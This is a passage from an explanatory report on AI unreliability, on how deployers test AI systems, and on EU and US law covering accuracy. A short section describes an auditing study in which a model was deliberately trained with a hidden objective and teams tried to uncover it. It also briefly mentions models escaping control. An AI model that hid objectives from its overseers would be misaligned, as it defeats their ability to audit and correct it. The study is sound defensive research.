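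Long arguments require very reliable checking, though. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each of which has to be correct, and after review each has an independent 99.9% chance of being so. The chance that the whole argument is correct is only about 90%:

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

For the whole process to be 99% reliable, each step would need to be about 99.99% reliable. Reviewers could also approve every step without noticing that one is missing. For decades, people missed the effect of CFCs on the ozone layer because no one thought to consider it, not because anyone made an arithmetic error.

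Developers can also use problems with known answers to test AI systems that do research. They could plant errors in safety papers and count how many the system finds, or build a model with a known fault and ask the system to find it. Researchers at Anthropic gave people a test of the second kind in 2025. They trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams, who didn't know what it was, to investigate. Three of the teams found it. The fourth failed, but it could only talk to the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data.

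This turns part of safety research into a task that ordinary testing can handle. The difficulty is distribution shift, because people chose and planted the fault in that experiment, while a future model may have a kind of fault that nobody has imagined. Finding every planted fault shows only that a system can find faults like those. But if it misses many of them, no one should rely on its safety research yet, and it is useful to learn this before the system helps to train a successor.

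Formal proof gives the strongest assurance where people can use it. A simple program can check every step of a proof, so it doesn't matter whether the AI system that wrote it was careless, confused or dishonest. But "honest" and "harmless" have no agreed mathematical definition, so no one can yet prove that a successor will be either. As with the airline's payment system, proofs are more useful for the ordinary software around the model. For example, engineers could require the AI system to prove that the program confining its successor never sends data outside a particular machine.

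## Who has to do the ordinary testing, and is it done?

Few organisations will have to test an AI system that does safety research. Most of the systems that have hurt people did more routine work, and a modest check could have exposed many of their faults. Michigan's MIDAS software, which screened unemployment claims for fraud, falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. Brian Russell, one of those accused, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

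Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use his case in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* to argue that many AI products on the market don't work. Shevlane and colleagues cited this paper when they left incompetence to existing tests.

Suppose half of the software's accusations were false. If officials had investigated ten of them at random before acting on the rest, the chance of finding all ten correct would have been about one in 1,000:

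0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

Such a check takes no knowledge of AI, but it has to be somebody's job.

### Why the work tends to fall on deployers

A general-purpose model has no single task, so its developer can't test for all the real-world complexity that Shah and colleagues call the main cause of mistakes. The deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, knows what counts as a right answer, who the users are and what would happen if the model failed.

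Sometimes neither the vendor nor the customer takes responsibility. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California ran Amazon's facial recognition product, Rekognition, on its default setting to compare members of Congress with a database of mugshots. Rekognition falsely matched 28 of them. Amazon replied that police should accept only matches with at least 95% or 99% confidence. But as Raji and colleagues recount, Amazon had used thresholds of 80% or 85% when promoting the product, and the advice to raise them was in manuals that users didn't read. At least one police client said it hadn't known it needed to change the setting.

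Deployers also control conditions that no developer can test for them. In one year, police in Las Vegas used unsuitable pictures in almost half of their facial recognition searches, so they could have learned little about the accuracy of those searches from good test results on clear photographs.

Many deployers lack the skill to test what they buy. After the BBC revealed in 2014 that international students were having other people sit their English exams in Britain, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for cheats. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office started cancelling visas, though it lacked the expertise to check these results and had not yet asked an expert about the voice evidence. Experts later put the error rate between 1% and 30%. If that is the share of "invalid" verdicts that were wrong, ETS wrongly rejected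 between about 340 and 10,000 tests.

### Four groups of failure

Raji and colleagues started with a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, crowdsourced from journalists. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which someone had described the technology as AI or data-driven and its failure had caused the reported harm. They sorted these cases by cause, revising their categories as they went.

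The collection can't show how common each failure is, because journalists report striking cases and miss others. It also covers more than incompetence, including deliberate attacks and false advertising.

| Group | Example | Can robustness testing catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Inferring criminality from a face | Not if the answer key is wrong too |
| Engineering failures | A benefits formula built on faulty records | Usually |
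| Post-deployment failures | A search engine that misread advice about seizures | Only in conditions the testers thought of |
| Communication failures | An "AI" bookkeeper that was mostly human accountants | Only if the tester is independent of the seller |

Testing has the most trouble with impossible tasks. Raji and colleagues consider predictive policing impossible in practice because accurate records of when and where crimes happen don't exist. Victims don't report every crime, and police record more crime where they patrol more. If testers score such a system against next year's arrests, it may do well in every district and season because it has learned where the police go. The buyer will then conclude that it predicts crime, and more testing against the same records would strengthen that belief.

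To catch this, someone has to ask, before any testing, whether the answer key measures the right thing. Raji and colleagues accept that such criticism can rest on contested moral or philosophical grounds, which makes it harder to use than a record of plain failures.

Engineering failures are much easier to find. Idaho built a formula to limit Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Its developers had to throw out two-thirds of their records because of entry errors and data that made no sense. The state called the formula a trade secret until a court ordered its disclosure, and the officials who reviewed appeals felt they lacked the authority and the expertise to question its results. Comparing the formula's limits with experienced caseworkers' assessments of the same people would probably have exposed the problem.

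Testing can also find a fault that better accuracy won't fix. Nest Labs sold a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that people could silence by waving at it. The company found in testing that the alarm could switch itself off by accident, and it was recalled in 2014. No sensor recognises a wave perfectly, so the alarm needed a failsafe.

In one post-deployment failure, a language model in Google's search engine misread a page about seizures and presented the things not to do as advice. A tester who thought to try negated sentences could have found this error. Post-deployment failures also include deliberate attacks, which ordinary testing leaves out.

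Whether testing finds communication failures depends on who does it. In 2018 Microsoft said its Chinese-to-English translation system was as accurate as a human translator. The claim no longer held when outside researchers had evaluators judge whole documents instead of single sentences, or compared the system with expert translators.

### How much testing deployers do

Nobody has a full count of how often this testing is done. Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 65% of American hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had checked for bias. The hospitals described their own practices, mostly with single-purpose software, which is easier to test than a chatbot. The shares may have risen since the survey.

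Local checks matter because a model can work well in one hospital and badly in another. Hundreds of hospitals adopted a model from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Raji and colleagues report that outside researchers tested the model and found that its risk estimates fit other hospitals poorly.

A hospital can't safely rely on published studies instead. Raji and colleagues cite a review of 81 non-randomised studies that compared diagnostic AI with clinicians. The median study compared the AI with only four experts, and more than 90% of the studies didn't give full access to their data and code.

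Even a test that finds a problem may change nothing. New York's transit authority went ahead with its facial recognition programme after a trial had a reported error rate of 100%.

There is less evidence about AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says systematic evaluations of their reliability are limited and unstandardised. It suggests that deployers could first pilot a system in a sandbox, a closed environment where its errors do no damage. But it warns that some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use.

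A single deployer, such as a hospital, can't run enough tests to learn much about rare failures. Many similar hospitals could learn more by pooling their results, but the developer or a regulator is better placed to collect them than any one hospital.

### Accuracy duties in European law

The EU's AI Act puts the main duty to ensure accuracy on the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market. According to *Article 15*, the European Commission's online guide to that article of the Act, "high-risk" systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lives. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

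According to *Recital 74*, part of the EU AI Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the appropriate level of accuracy depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. This fits the idea that people can judge a mistake only in context. But Article 15 sets no minimum score, and a hospital couldn't tell from a declared average whether the system fails on the same patients every time or on different ones.

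The high-risk list includes emergency triage. A hospital that turned a general-purpose chatbot into a triage assistant would take on a provider's duties, including those in Article 15. Coding agents and airline customer service aren't on the list, so Article 15 wouldn't normally cover a European company whose agent deleted its database.

None of these accuracy duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and the national bodies that check compliance were late. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new dates are:

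- 2 December 2027 for the uses that the act lists, such as hiring and decisions about public benefits
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices

Systems on the market before their compliance date have to meet the duties only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A European counterpart of MIDAS that was already running and counted as high-risk AI could therefore operate unchanged for almost four more years before it had to meet Article 15.

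### Duties on the largest models

The act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the act's rules for general-purpose AI, quotes the definition. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely.

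A mistake that any weaker model would also make fits this definition poorly. An accident would fit better if it happened because people trusted the most advanced models with work they would never give to a weaker one.

The code requires developers who sign it to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Unreliability isn't one of them, but an appendix lists "lack of performance reliability", a tendency to hallucinate, and the use of a model for jobs it isn't suited to as possible sources of systemic risk. Developers must also look for other risks, drawing on examples that include major accidents and harm to critical infrastructure. A developer could therefore decide that unreliability needs testing, but the code leaves much of that decision to the developer.

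The rules for testing call for evaluators to repeat tests under different conditions and document how the test differs from the real world, which is good practice for reliability too. They also require evaluators to bring out everything a model can do, which is less useful for judging how it usually performs.

Reporting duties cover incompetence more fully, because they depend on the harm, whatever its cause. If a model's involvement leads to a death, the developer must send a first report within ten days of learning of that involvement. For serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the limit is two days. The developer must also analyse the root cause. These reports could show which mistakes are common, but only after the mistakes have caused harm.

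Few companies would have to do any of this. The experts who led the drafting assumed the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

### A standard for cars and a law for frontier models

Raji and colleagues suggest that the AI industry could borrow from older safety standards, including ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctions in a car's electronics, such as a broken sensor. A newer standard, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough, which is very close to what incompetence means for an AI system. For example, a working camera may fail to make out a pedestrian against a low sun.

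Under ISO 21448, engineers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They test the known hazards directly and look for unknown ones through simulation and road driving, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also consider foreseeable misuse by drivers.

Like other safety engineering methods, this one depends on a defined function and known operating conditions. The hospital could specify both for its triage assistant and test the assistant the same way.

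California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, focuses instead on catastrophic risk. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they assess and reduce this risk, which it defines as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or an act like murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

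Suppose an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line by mistake, and the blackout kills 60 people. That is enough deaths for the California law, but the accident probably wouldn't count because it takes none of those forms. The European code would require the developer to report it.

Other American laws could still apply. The Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive, according to Raji and colleagues. Suing over a defective product was harder, and as of 2022, defective software had never led to a verdict under product liability law. One difficulty is that no amount of testing can prove complex software free of faults, so a court can't easily decide how much testing would have been reasonable. Raji and colleagues reply that this matters for obscure faults but not for products that fail at their basic job.

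### Is unreliability neglected?

Raji and colleagues observe that most AI ethics guidelines and policy proposals assume that the systems work and discuss whether they are fair, explainable or open to misuse. They borrow the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a technology's advertising in order to warn about its power. They thought fears of losing control of an extremely intelligent system were very premature in 2022, because such a system would first have to work.

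Later events have weakened that last argument. AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers, and a system can be excellent at hacking and still poor at triage. But the case for paying more attention to unreliability doesn't depend on dismissing other dangers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has separate sections on reliability and loss of control. It finds that AI systems generally became more reliable after January 2025 and that companies deployed them much more widely as a result. Hallucinations became less common, although systems still often made mistakes on complex tasks. In one study it cites, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. The report concludes that no combination of methods yet ensures the reliability that critical uses require. Its evidence dates from before December 2025. Models have improved since, but the later tests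 of repeated success don't overturn that conclusion.

The opposing view is that frontier evaluators are scarce and should work on dangers that nobody else will look for. Evaluations take time and expertise. The European code treats 20 working days as a suitable period for most of them, and suggests a relevant doctorate or three years' experience as typical qualifications for evaluators. The experts who led its drafting wanted the EU's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that very few suitable candidates would work for a government. Moving such people from testing for bioweapons risks to testing how chatbots handle refunds would be a poor use of their skills.

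The International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reflects similar concerns, updating its priorities in response to more capable and widely used autonomous agents and to growing misuse. More capable agents also raise questions of reliability, so the update doesn't imply that mistakes can be ignored.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the two kinds of testing need different people. A nurse who knows which patients get worse quickly may be more useful for testing a triage assistant than an expert on pathogens. So it is reasonable to leave incompetence out of frontier evaluations, but only if deployers and the companies that build products on these models have the money, skill and obligation to test for it. The hospital survey suggests that many hospitals don't test enough. The law firm Hogan Lovells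 adds that contracts and purchasing decisions are often based on the assumption that an AI system's performance is stable and its failures foreseeable.

Commercial pressure fills part of the gap. Raji and colleagues note that companies have a financial interest in making their products work, and that many tools for monitoring deployed systems already exist. This pressure is strongest when the customer suffers from the failure. An airline that loses money on wrong refunds can complain to its supplier or find another. The people MIDAS accused hadn't chosen the software and couldn't switch, and the same is true of anyone whose benefits, visa or job application depends on an AI system that somebody else bought.
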